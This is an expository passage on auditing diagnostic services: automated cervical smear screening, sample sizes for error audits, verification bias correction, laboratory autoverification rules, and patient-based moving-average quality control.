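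The AutoPap process found significantly more slides with doubtful cells or worse, and significantly more with low-grade lesions or worse. Much of the gain may have come from the second reading. In the analysis by Renshaw and colleagues, re-reading the high-scoring slides found 80 that the first reader had missed, compared with 11 for random re-reading. More slides were re-read in the high-scoring group, but it still yielded roughly five times as many per slide.

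The overall result does not show that it was safe to leave a quarter of the slides unread, because extra abnormal slides found among the high scores could outweigh those missed in the archive. The researchers also established the true diagnosis only where the two processes disagreed, so an abnormal slide that both missed presumably counted as normal. The comparison between the processes is still fair, but both will have looked more sensitive than they were.

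AutoPap sorts the slides that need a human reading into five ranks, the lowest of which scores just above the unread group. In routine use at the laboratory described in *Does Use of the AutoPap Assisted Primary Screener Improve Cytologic Diagnosis?*, 14 of 313 abnormal slides were in the lowest rank, and no slide in the two lowest ranks had a high-grade lesion or cancer. The unread group therefore probably contains some mild abnormalities and few serious ones, although 313 slides are too few to rule out a rare missed cancer.

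A laboratory also needs people to read the slides that the machine cannot process. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, AutoPap failed to process 977 of 9,665 specimens. Twelve of those were abnormal, including one with a high-grade lesion.

American rules do not clearly require routine human review of slides that only AutoPap has classed as normal. The 10% rule seems to exclude them because it covers cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative. A separate clause requires laboratories that use automated devices to follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other requirements that apply. The five-year look-back does cover these slides, because it extends to all negative specimens, but it starts only after a woman has a serious diagnosis.

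BD, the system's present maker, still sells it as the FocalPoint, with the option of leaving up to 25% of slides unread. Hologic's newer Genius system is more conservative. It uses a machine-learning algorithm to select cells for display, but a human reviewer decides the diagnosis for each slide, according to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*.

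### How many reviews an audit needs

Suppose a service re-examines n of its released negatives and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n

After 300 reviews without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free reviews. The Mayo Clinic laboratory that looks for traces of leukaemia re-examines 14 negative cases a month, or 168 a year. If it found no errors in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

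Detecting a change takes more reviews. Suppose a service normally gets 0.1% of its negatives wrong and wants to know if the rate has doubled to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The standard formula is:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate, p₁ is the raised rate, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 8,000 reviews. In that many, the reviewers would expect 8 errors at the normal rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and raising an alarm at 13 or more errors would come close to the intended performance.

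The time this takes depends on the share of cases the service audits. The table assumes 2,000 negative results a day.

| Share audited | Reviews per day | Days to complete 8,000 reviews | Extra wrong results released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 400 | 800 |
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 4 | 8 |

At the American limit of 100 slides a day, 8,000 reviews would take one cytotechnologist 80 working days. A 10% audit would need two people reading at that limit every day, whether or not anything was wrong.

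The table makes detection look slightly easier than it is, because it counts only cases released after the failure began. Soon after a failure begins, most of a service's latest 8,000 reviews will be of cases released before it, which makes the failure harder to detect.

Large failures take far fewer reviews to detect. In the earlier example, where sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the share of wrong negatives rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and the same formula gives about 115 reviews. That service released roughly 920 negatives a day after the failure, so a 1% audit would need 12 or 13 days and a 10% audit just over one day. The service would miss nearly 400 additional patients before the 1% audit raised an alarm.

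### From an audit to an estimate of sensitivity

An audit can also show what share of disease a service finds. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases and flags 500 for a radiologist, who confirms disease in 400. The software releases the other 9,500 as normal. Reviewers re-examine a random 950 of those and find 2 with disease.

The service checked every flagged case but only a tenth of the released ones, so each error in the audit represents about ten among all the released cases. The 2 errors therefore imply about 20 missed patients, and the sensitivity is about 400 out of 420, or 95%. Adding the audited cases without this adjustment would give 400 out of 402, or 99.5%. If the service followed up only its flagged cases, its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

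This is verification bias and its correction in their simplest form. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the general method in 1983. It combines the share of patients with each test result and the share of verified patients in each group who had the disease:

sensitivity = (flagged share × diseased share of flagged) / (flagged share × diseased share of flagged + released share × diseased share of released)

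In the example, the flagged cases contribute 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.040, and the released cases contribute 0.95 × 2/950, or 0.002. Dividing 0.040 by the total, 0.042, again gives 95%.

The correction can be large. A presentation published by ASCCP, an American society for the prevention of cervical cancer, gives results from a trial of an HPV test in 33,400 women. About 6,000 of them had a diagnosis from colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Among those women, the HPV test appeared to detect 93% of severe precancers and cancers, but the adjusted figure was 78%. The smear's detection rate fell from 59% to 50%. The adjustment raised the HPV test's specificity from 48% to 89%, presumably because women with a normal result were less likely to have the examination.

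Begg and Greenes's method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to verify does not depend on whether the patient has the disease. Researchers can relax this assumption by also adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age. A random draw guarantees that the assumption holds, but ordinary care usually violates it. Suppose doctors had instead chosen the 950 released patients with the most worrying symptoms and found disease in 12. Multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 120 missed patients and a sensitivity of 77%, although the service had found 95% of the disease.

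Random selection removes this bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. When an audit finds 2 errors, the average over repeated audits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. The number of missed patients could therefore be between 2 and 72, and the sensitivity between 85% and 99%, which means the service could be missing anywhere from one in 100 to one in seven diseased patients. If it ran ten such audits and they averaged 2 errors each, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to about 93% to 97%.

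The sensitivity estimate also helps auditors avoid mistaking a rise in disease for a software failure. If the disease becomes twice as common and the software works as before, the share of wrong negatives will roughly double and may set off the audit's alarm. But the number of confirmed positives will double too, so the estimated sensitivity will stay at 95%.

### When the reviewers make mistakes

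All these calculations treat the reviewer as always right. If reviewers recognise only 70% of errors, the 0.1% and 0.2% in the earlier example look like 0.07% and 0.14%, and the number of reviews needed rises from 8,000 to about 11,500. At the 27% that Renshaw and colleagues found for routine re-screening, about 30,000 reviews are needed. A 1% audit at 2,000 results a day would take about four years to reach that number.

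Errors missed in the re-reading also make the estimate of sensitivity too high. If the 2 errors found in the audit of 950 were only 27% of those present, the service missed about 74 patients and its sensitivity was 84%. This could explain much of the gap between the 95% sensitivity that American laboratories calculate for themselves and the 80% found in blinded studies.

Reviewers can also call a correct negative abnormal. If they do this in 0.5% of cases, their false findings outnumber the real ones five to one at the normal error rate, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 39,000 reviews. The usual remedy is to have a more expert person or a further test settle every disagreement before it counts as an error.

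A service can correct for its reviewers' misses if it knows how often they occur, but re-reading negatives does not measure this. Renshaw and colleagues point out that the re-screened slides include no known abnormal ones on which to test the reviewer. At McGill University Health Center in Montreal, they used a different design on 51,792 smears from 2006 to 2008. One cytotechnologist first looked at each slide, typically for 45 to 90 seconds. A second then read it fully without knowing the first result, and a pathologist decided the diagnosis if either had found something abnormal.

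Because the quick readers saw every slide, including the plainly abnormal ones, the laboratory could measure the share of abnormal slides they missed and use it to correct its estimate of the full reading's sensitivity. For example, if quick readers catch half of the abnormal slides, each abnormal slide that they caught and the full reading missed counts as two. The corrected sensitivity of the full reading was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. For individual cytotechnologists, it ranged from 64% to 100%.

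The study also tested whether a laboratory could avoid this work by monitoring each reader's positivity rate. In the first period, readers' positivity rates correlated closely with their sensitivity (0.83). In the second period the correlation was 0.28, and it disappeared in a subset of readers who together reached 95% sensitivity. Renshaw and colleagues explain that when a reader makes few mistakes, those mistakes change the rate very little, so differences in personal style obscure their effect. The comparison covered at most 15 readers, in a population with a fairly stable amount of disease.

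Reviewers may also search less carefully when they know they are auditing, because they expect a slide that a colleague has already passed to be normal. This could help to explain why re-screeners miss so much, but abnormal slides that a first reader missed are also harder to spot, and the trial figures do not separate the two causes. A service can reduce the problem by returning audit cases to the ordinary queue unmarked, along with some known abnormal cases. The service can also use the known cases to measure the reviewers' miss rate.

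Abnormalities that both readers miss are harder to correct for. Suppose 10 of every 100 abnormal slides contain so few abnormal cells that neither the first reader nor the reviewer recognises them. Those 10 never enter the count, and the correction used at McGill cannot recover them because it assumes that the two readers miss slides independently. The same could happen if software learned from radiologists' reports and radiologists from the same tradition then audited it. Testing the reviewers with known cases that are easy to spot would make this worse, because they would appear to miss very little.

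Only a check that doesn't depend on reading the same image can expose such errors. The repeat smears at the Christie Hospital did this in part. A biopsy, an HPV test or the patient's later history can do more, but they cost more or take longer.

### Re-reading old slides after a cancer

The five-year look-back uses later history, and it finds many more errors per slide than random re-reading. The state laboratory in CDC's table found about 136 abnormal slides per 1,000 in its look-back and 7 per 1,000 in its random sample. Most of this difference is probably real, because women who develop serious disease are more likely to have had abnormal cells on their earlier slides. Hindsight may account for some of it. A reviewer who knows the patient later had cancer has a reason to search longer and to call a doubtful cell abnormal.

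Researchers can limit hindsight bias by hiding which slides came from patients with cancer. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit of negative slides that preceded cervical cancer, in which the organisers mixed each slide with two others. Three pathologists, each with 30 years of experience, read the whole set independently, and at least two had to agree. A pathologist who knows that the set comes from a cancer audit may still read it more suspiciously than an ordinary day's work.

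*Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a similar comparison. Reviewers re-read 61 negative smears from 41 women who developed cervical cancer within five and a half years, and 122 from women without cervical disease. They changed 16 of the 59 readable smears from the cancer patients (27%) to abnormal, and none of the other 122. The reviewers were therefore probably not just calling more smears abnormal in general.

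Another 43 smears from the women with cancer still looked negative. The first reader may have made no mistake in those cases, because the sample may have contained no abnormal cells or the disease may have developed later. Re-reading therefore cannot find every false negative a patient receives.

The reviewers changed the results of 52% of the earlier smears from women with glandular tumours, compared with 16% for squamous tumours, the more common type. A random audit that finds 2 errors could not reveal this kind of weakness. But even a carefully blinded look-back cannot measure the overall error rate, because it includes only women whose disease was found. It leaves out women whose missed lesion healed or remains undiagnosed, and those who went to another laboratory. It also begins years after the failure.

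### Why the sample should still be random

Random re-screening seems to catch few mistakes for the effort it takes. In the AutoPap trial, it lowered the laboratory's false negative rate by less than 1%. Renshaw and colleagues conclude that it is extremely ineffective at detecting errors and cannot be used to calculate the first reader's false negative rate.

Random re-examination gives every released result a known chance of selection, whatever the patient's symptoms, the software's score or the later outcome. It is therefore the only check on negative results described so far that gives an unbiased error rate, provided that the second examination is accurate or the service has measured how often it fails. Renshaw's objection concerns the quality of the second reading and would apply equally to slides chosen in any other way.

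A service can also examine more of the cases it suspects, as AutoPap and some proposals for clearing scans without a radiologist do, and still use random selection, provided that it draws some cases from the rest and weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 14 of the 20 missed patients in the earlier example are among the 1,000 released cases with the highest scores, and the service splits its 950 reviews equally between those 1,000 and the other 8,500. It can then expect to find about 7 errors instead of 2, which gives staff more to investigate. Each error found in the high-scoring group counts as about 2 missed patients, and each error found in the low-scoring group counts as about 18.

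The estimate of the total improves much less. Its standard error falls only from about 13 missed patients to 11, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 8,500 low-scoring cases, where reviewers will usually find nothing. Newer statistical methods try to reduce this uncertainty further by combining a few reviewed cases with many unreviewed ones.

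## Laboratory computers that release results, from the 1990s

A second reader can check one slide in ten, but a large laboratory produces blood results far too quickly for that. Titus (2022) reports that the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory produces one result per second, averaged over the day. From the 1990s, laboratories instead wrote down the things a specialist looks for in a result and programmed a computer to check every result for them.

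### Following two results through the rules

The Turkish laboratory that Çinpolat describes uses eight kinds of check. The table shows how they apply to two potassium results from different patients, assuming a reference interval (the range expected in healthy people) of 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/l.

| Check | What stops the release | Potassium 4.4, previously 4.2 | Potassium 5.0, previously 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
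| Control status | The latest control samples broke a Westgard rule | In order | In order |
| Instrument flags | The analyser reported a clot, a reagent fault or carry-over from another sample | None | None |
| Serum indices | The sample contains too much haemoglobin, bilirubin or fat | Clear | Clear |
| Measuring range | The value lies beyond what the analyser can measure accurately | Inside | Inside |
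| Critical value | The value is dangerous enough to need a call to the clinician | No | No |
| Delta check | The value differs by more than 14.4% from one in the last 90 days | +4.8% | +22% |
| Consistency | The value conflicts with another result from the same patient | No conflict | No conflict |
| Release limits | The value lies outside the reference interval | Inside | Inside |
| Outcome | | Released | Held |

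The middleware runs all the checks together, holds any result that fails even one, and shows the specialist which rule was broken. The potassium of 5.0 would look normal to anyone who did not know the patient's last value. It may reflect a real change, a damaged sample or a mislabeled tube. The specialist can check whether the patient's other results have changed too, and ask for a new sample if they have.

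Consistency rules flag combinations of results that disease rarely produces. Some blood tubes contain potassium EDTA, which prevents clotting. If a little of it gets into a chemistry sample, it raises the potassium and lowers the measured calcium. The Turkish rules therefore hold a potassium above 7 mmol/l when the calcium is below 8 mg/dl. *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) describes rules at the University of Iowa that caught albumin results higher than the total protein. Albumin is one of the proteins in that total, so the combination is impossible and usually means that the analyser failed to detect a bubble or a short sample.

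The serum indices are mainly used to deal with damaged samples. In haemolysis, red blood cells burst and release their contents, including potassium, into the serum. The Mayo Clinic's middleware holds the potassium result and releases any of the patient's other results that haemolysis does not affect. Haemolysis can also falsely lower the measured troponin T, a protein that rises after a heart attack, so a damaged sample could hide a heart attack. In a 2022 conference talk that Titus reports, Darci Block, co-director of the laboratory, said that the laboratory sets a strict haemolysis limit around the troponin values doctors use to make decisions. For AST, a liver enzyme that haemolysis raises, the laboratory relaxed the limit at high concentrations, where the added amount matters less. The share of AST samples it had to collect again fell from 8.1% to 1.5%.

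### What a delta check can detect

A delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one. The Turkish laboratory calculates the largest change that it will accept from two sources of variation, each expressed as a percentage:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(analyser's variation² + patient's own variation²)

The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95% of changes in a stable patient fall within it. In Rimac and colleagues' table, a healthy person's potassium varies with a standard deviation of 3.9%. If the analyser adds variation with a standard deviation of 2%, the limit is about 12%, slightly tighter than the Turkish limit of 14.4%.

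The check was designed largely to find samples from the wrong patient, and it does this best when a result varies much more between people than within one person. Creatinine does, with a standard deviation of 16.2% between people and 4.4% within one person, compared with 5.3% and 3.9% for potassium. If someone swapped the tubes of two healthy people, the creatinine check would trigger about 45% of the time and the potassium check about 14%, assuming these figures, the same 2% for the analyser and the Turkish limits (17.9% for creatinine). The check should detect more swaps among hospital patients, who differ more from each other.

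Rimac and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to reserve delta checks for frequently ordered tests on which each person's results stay within a narrow range. They also suggest comparing a hospital patient's results only with those from the previous two to five days, because real changes become more likely over longer periods. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* points out that the check cannot help with a new patient.

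### How many results the rules release

Krasowski and colleagues report that the Iowa laboratory released 40% of its results automatically at first and 99.5% after 13 years. The laboratory began with simple rules in its information system and moved most of them to middleware, where it could add interference limits, dilution procedures and checks for contaminated samples. By the end, it released even most critical values automatically. Automatic release was least common for tests such as lithium and methotrexate, mostly because staff had to dilute samples by hand.

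Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, report a lower rate from a hospital in Shenyang, China. Their system handles four blood-clotting tests and passed 78.9% of 83,699 samples in six months. Each test alone passed 91% to 96% of the time, but the system releases a sample's results only if all four pass and are consistent with each other. The researchers based the release limits partly on the middle 90% of a year's results and adjusted them for patients who were pregnant or taking drugs such as warfarin.

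These percentages are weak evidence about safety. The Turkish laboratory's 71% counts individual results, while the Chinese figure counts whole samples. The patients also differ, and a hospital with many seriously ill people will have more results outside the limits. Laboratories also treat stable abnormal results differently. The Turkish rules hold them, whereas the Chinese system can release a result outside its limits if it is close to the patient's previous one. This reduces the work of reviewing results from people with chronic illness, but a repeated error can be released because it matches the earlier one.

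### Why a shared bias passes

Suppose patients' true potassium values follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.3 mmol/l and a standard deviation of 0.4. A fault then lowers every result by 0.2. Ignoring random error, the release limits of 3.5 to 5.1 would have this effect:

| Per 10,000 potassium results | Normal working | Every result 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Held because they appear low | 228 | 668 |
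| Released | 9,544 | 9,270 |
| Held because they appear high | 228 | 62 |
| Truly high but released as normal | 0 | 166 |

The middleware still releases almost 93% of results, and 73% of patients with truly high potassium now receive a normal result. More results are held as low, but the specialist sees each one as a separate case that may well be genuine.

The delta check adds little. Under the same assumptions as before, it would hold results from about 6% of stable patients instead of 2%, and only while their previous results predate the fault. Once both results have the same bias, the difference between them is correct again. Only the control-status rule tests the instrument directly, and it depends on the fault affecting controls in the same way as patients' blood.

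A milder version of this problem occurred while the Turkish laboratory was testing its rules. The laboratory had initially widened the release limits for electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium, by the allowable error. Unstable voltage or changes in the water's conductivity could then alter results slightly without exceeding the delta limits, and the middleware kept approving these results until specialists noticed the problem during manual review. Çinpolat reports that few samples were affected and that the laboratory narrowed the limits to the reference interval.

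That change will stop more results near the edges, but a potassium of 4.3 that should have been 4.5 will still pass. Once the system went live, passing results no longer received the review that had exposed the problem. Çinpolat acknowledges the lack of real-time monitoring based on patients' results as a shortcoming.

A shared error can also last for years even when people are checking the method. Westgard QC's *Could your laboratory catch this error?* describes a reagent problem that affected the same test at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Virginia. The Mayo Clinic estimated that the problem could produce 50 false positives for every 1,000 patients tested in a month. Both centres tested a few patient samples with the old and new batches of reagent, as is usual, but this did not reveal the growing shift in results.

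### Testing the rules

A laboratory has to show that its rules work before it lets them release results. Marquardt, Stang and colleagues (2019) give detailed advice in AUTO15, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). They recommend applying the rules in a consistent order, starting with the one most likely to fail, and warn that a misplaced bracket can change what a rule does. They also caution that rule sets bought from a vendor can be ineffective or even dangerous if they do not suit the laboratory's instruments and patients. The guideline also covers version control and periodic revalidation.

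The Croatian recommendations divide testing into two phases. In the first, staff enter invented cases with values below, above and exactly at every limit, along with impossible ages, missing results and instrument errors. In the second, they compare the computer's decisions with manual verification of patients' results, without letting the computer release anything. Any result that the computer accepts but a person would have held requires careful review. Rimac and colleagues also call for a check whenever the rules or analytical methods change, and at least once a year at first.

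The amount of testing varies. The Turkish laboratory tested for about six months and evaluated roughly 1.3 million results, including some from samples that staff had deliberately contaminated. An American hospital's procedure, *Auto Verification on Abbott Analyzer*, requires one passing case for each test and one failing case at each limit. Beaumont Laboratory's 2019 procedure, *Autoverification on Abbott Chemistry Analyzer*, provides for yearly validation.

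Invented cases can miss faults in the connection between the analyser and the middleware. When the Mayo Clinic replaced its instruments, a new analyser sent a different message for haemolysis from the old one. Nobody had updated the middleware to recognise the new message, so it failed to hold haemolysed samples for three tests. A technologist eventually noticed a result that should have been held. Block said in her talk that the laboratory had done too little wet testing, which runs real samples through the whole system and would have shown the new message. Dry testing, which uses simulated messages, covers many more situations but reproduces only the messages the testers expect. Marquardt and colleagues had warned in 2019 that messages can differ even between models from the same manufacturer.

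Both kinds of test show whether the rules respond correctly to the values they receive. A test case can confirm that the middleware holds back a potassium result of 5.2, but not that the analyser will report 5.2 when that is the true value.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Studies usually judge a rule set by whether specialists would have made the same decisions. In May 2017, Wang and colleagues' system passed 10,828 samples. Two reviewers would have held five of them, which probably contained small clots. The researchers added consistency rules to detect such samples. In June, the reviewers objected to none of the 11,257 samples that passed.

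With no errors in that many samples, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.027%. At that rate, about 18 of the 66,000 samples released over the next six months would have been faulty, counting only faults that the reviewers could recognise. The researchers infer that the system is at least as safe as manual verification. Part of their evidence is that no patient or clinician had reported an obvious mistake in nearly two years, but a silent failure would not have prompted any reports either.

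In *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić describe a larger comparison in Croatia, in which seven specialists assessed 246,579 results. The rules passed 198,879 results, and the specialists disagreed with 45 of those decisions. The specialists would have released 2,057 of the results that the rules held.

Close agreement between reviewers and the middleware is weaker evidence than it appears, because both use much the same information, and it doesn't include the true value. If every potassium result is 0.2 too low, both will still approve most of them. Laboratories also often base their limits on what their specialists would accept, as Rimac and colleagues recommend, which itself produces some of the agreement.

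Two reviewers who release nearly everything will also agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a computer and a reviewer each release 90% of results, they will agree on 82% even if they choose at random. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Çinpolat reports in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* that agreement between the system's rules and seven independent reviewers ranged from minimal to moderate. If specialists differ that much, a laboratory's verdict on the same rules can depend on which reviewer it chooses.

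Remeasuring a random sample of released tubes on a different instrument would be a stronger test, because it could reveal a bias that both people and rules miss. But it would be expensive. Ruling out an error rate above 0.02% would take about 15,000 repeat measurements without an error.

### The case for automation

Manual verification cannot reliably detect a small shared bias either. Block described manual verification as tedious work that led to fatigue and potential errors. If results arrive at one per second, reviewing each for five seconds would take 15 eight-hour shifts a day. A tired or inexperienced reviewer may miss an albumin result higher than the total protein, whereas the computer checks for this every time.

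Automation also gets results to doctors sooner. In Shenyang, the median time from the end of analysis to verification fell from 41 minutes to 15. In the Turkish hospital, emergency results arrived 6 minutes earlier and routine results 12 minutes earlier. Staff can spend the time they save on the results that the rules hold, although in June 2017 Wang and colleagues' reviewers found nothing wrong with 71% of the held samples.

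Automated release should therefore be compared with manual verification as busy people perform it. Even so, people noticed both the altered electrolytes in Türkiye and the unrecognised haemolysis message at the Mayo Clinic. When a laboratory releases 99.5% of its results automatically, its staff have few chances to notice similar problems.

### Large-scale errors at the Mayo Clinic

Ford's *Finding and fixing large-scale laboratory errors* (2013) gives a fuller account of the Mayo Clinic errors that Baumann had described to Fantz. In a year with more than 5.5 million results, the central laboratory recorded 2,053 errors or failures to carry out a step as planned, about one for every 2,700 results. Staff had to revise results after 693 of these events, and 15 events affected more than 20 patients each.

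Ford describes several ways such errors come to light. Controls and patient data often reveal a problem before the manufacturer announces it. Sometimes the manufacturer announces it first, and may say only that results over a certain period could be wrong. Clinicians also ask about results that make no sense. Ford does not say how the laboratory discovered each of the 15 errors, but it caught most of them in real time.

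One such question came from a resident, a doctor in training, whose patient appeared to have a very high chloride level. The emergency laboratory had repeated the test and got the same result, but the central laboratory's analyser gave a normal one. A common over-the-counter medicine was interfering with the emergency laboratory's method, although the manufacturer had reported no significant interference in its instructions.

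The false results were recognisable by a low or negative anion gap (sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate), and a negative gap is physiologically improbable. The emergency laboratory therefore began sending samples with a high chloride or a low gap to the central laboratory for confirmation. This protects patients against that interference, but Baumann remarked that the same large-scale error never seems to happen twice.

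### Finding and correcting the affected results

The Mayo Clinic uses a checklist for these investigations. Staff establish what the error is, what caused it and how long it has lasted. If they cannot correct the cause at once, they stop testing or move it to another system. They then work out which patients the error affected and what doctors may have done because of it. Finally, they decide whether to revise reports and offer new tests.

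If a fault began at one moment and persisted, a laboratory can find when it started and ended by bracketing. Staff retest stored samples on a system they know is working and compare the new results with the reported ones. They work backwards until the two agree. The first bad result then lies between the last sample that agrees and the first that does not. The same comparison after the repair identifies the last bad result.

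Staff need not retest every tube to find when a failure began. The Mayo Clinic laboratory handles about 8,000 specimens a day and can store chemistry samples for seven days, so a search might cover up to 56,000 tubes. Staff could find the start in about 16 steps by testing at the midpoint and halving the remaining period each time. A single retest can differ by chance, so they might measure ten tubes at each step, or about 160 in all. They would then retest the stored samples from the affected period and issue corrected reports. Patients with falsely normal results deserve priority because they may have no further tests planned.

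Bracketing does not work for a fault that comes and goes, or for an interference that affects only some patients. In the chloride case, staff searched the records for high results in people known to be taking the medicine and contacted their doctors individually. Some substances also change during storage, so a retest may differ from the original result even if that result was correct.

Cases are harder when the fault is older than the stored samples. If a laboratory keeps samples for seven days and an error has run for two years, the samples cover about 1% of that period. Baumann told Ford that when a manufacturer warns that calcium results may have been erratic over three months, a laboratory has almost no way to identify the affected patients. It can offer new tests, but these measure a patient's current calcium, not the level when the doctor acted on the original result.

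Paula Santrach, a Mayo Clinic physician who worked on the checklist with Baumann, favours telling too many people over telling too few. After one error, the clinic announced the problem publicly, opened a telephone line staffed by counsellors and arranged to retest patients. Baumann advised laboratories to inform clinicians before they have a full explanation, because finding the cause can take weeks or months.

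## Using patients' own results as a running check, revived since about 2015

Release rules check one patient's result at a time, so they rarely detect a fault that lowers every potassium result by 0.2 mmol/l. But the fault also lowers the laboratory's average potassium by the same amount. If the mix of patients is similar each day, that average should stay nearly constant while the analyser works properly, so a clear change suggests a fault. Patient-based quality control looks for such changes. It uses real blood, which avoids the problem of non-commutable control material, and it draws on normal results that nobody would otherwise look at again.

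### From the average of normals to middleware

In *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program Integrating K-Means Department Stratification*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the method to the "average of normals" that Hoffmann and Waid proposed in 1965. A laboratory averaged the results that fell within the normal range and compared one group of patients with the next. In Paxton's (2020) example, each group had 20 patients, and staff could learn of a fault only once a group was complete.

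In 1974 Brian Bull and colleagues published a version for blood counts. It tracks measures such as the average size of a patient's red cells, which differ little from person to person. The algorithm takes the square root of each result's distance from the previous average, averages these roots over 20 patients with their plus or minus signs, and squares the answer to get the change in the average. This limits the influence of a single very ill patient but still counts in full a shift that affects everyone. If 19 patients match the previous average and one is 25 units higher, an ordinary average rises by 1.25 units, but Bull's rises by only 0.06. If all 20 results are 1 unit higher, both averages rise by 1.

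Bull's algorithm became routine in haematology, but chemistry laboratories kept using control samples. Mark Cervinski, who directs clinical chemistry at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, told Paxton that haematology had no good, stable control material at the time, while chemistry did. Affordable computers also could not do the calculations in real time until about 2010.

By then the need for such checks had grown. At Cervinski's hospital the number of daily tests rose faster than the number of controls, and he estimated that an error could affect several hundred patients even if controls were run every two hours. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues consider patient-based control particularly important for laboratories that use autoverification, where a specialist no longer sees every result and may miss a run of odd values.

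LabCorp, a large American laboratory company, began introducing patient averages in its regional laboratories by 2013 and published results in 2015. An IFCC working group recommended wider use in 2019. Westgard (2020) is less enthusiastic in *Trying your patience while trying out Patient-Based QC*, where he counts this as roughly the fourth attempt to transform quality control with patient data and says someone rediscovers the idea every 15 years.

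### How the averages work

Modern versions recalculate the statistic after every result. In these formulas, xₜ is the latest result and n is the number of results in the window:

moving average: Mₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

exponentially weighted average: Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

moving median: the middle value of xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₙ₊₁ when sorted by size

The moving average gives equal weight to the last n results and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The exponentially weighted average never drops a result, but each one counts for less as newer ones come in. Its weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the average respond faster and fluctuate more. The moving median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest values are.

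Suppose patients' sodium results have a mean of 140 mmol/l and an SD of 3. Averages of 50 results then have an SD, called the standard error, of 3/√50, or 0.42 mmol/l. Limits at 3 standard errors lie about 1.3 mmol/l on either side of the mean.

A fault now adds 2 mmol/l to every result. Each affected result replaces an unaffected one and raises the average by 2/50, or 0.04 mmol/l. The average reaches the limit after 1.27/0.04, or about 32 results. Because patients' results vary, some alarms will come earlier and others later.

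An exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.039 has the same standard error but gives more weight to the newest results, so it reaches the limit after about 26 results. The median fluctuates about 25% more than the average when results follow a bell curve, so it needs wider limits and takes about 40 results to reach them.

If the analyser's own SD is 1 mmol/l, this fault is the 2 SD shift used earlier to test control samples. With two controls run after every 1,000 results, detecting that shift took about 2,900 results. The potassium fault of 0.2 mmol/l would bring a 50-result average to its limit after about 43 results. On average, fewer than one patient with truly high potassium would have received a normal result by then.

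### Why some tests need far more results

The calculation for the moving average amounts to:

results before the alarm ≈ 3 × SD × √n / shift

The formula holds only if the number of results it gives is no larger than n, the number in the window. Once every result in the window carries the error, the average has moved as far as it will go. If it is still inside the limits, only chance variation will set off the alarm. The window must therefore contain at least 9 × (SD/shift)² results. Sodium needs about 20, and a window of that size triggers the alarm after about 20 results instead of 32. But a short window misses smaller faults. To detect a shift of 1 mmol/l, the laboratory has to average at least 81 results.

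Doubling the variation between patients quadruples the number of results needed. The table applies the formula to four tests. The creatinine figures come from the Beijing hospital that Wei and colleagues studied, after they excluded wards with high values. The figures for CEA, a protein that doctors use to monitor some cancers, come from Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC*.

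| Test | SD of patients' results | Shift to detect | Smallest usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 3 mmol/l | 2 mmol/l | 20 |
| Potassium | 0.4 mmol/l | 0.2 mmol/l | 36 |
| Creatinine | 32 μmol/l | 8.7 μmol/l (12% of the mean) | about 120 |
| CEA | 46 ng/ml | 0.48 ng/ml (25% of the median) | about 83,000 |

No laboratory could use the last of these. Half the patients had a CEA below 1.9 ng/ml, but a few had values in the hundreds, and those few values account for nearly all the variation.

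### Extreme values and alarm limits

Laboratories therefore usually truncate the data, leaving results beyond a set cut-off out of the average. Van Andel, Henricks and colleagues (2022), in *Moving average quality control of routine chemistry and hematology parameters*, excluded results above 30 pmol/l for free thyroxine, a measure of thyroid function. Wei and colleagues instead replaced each extreme creatinine value with the cut-off. A laboratory can also compress high values by converting all results to logarithms.

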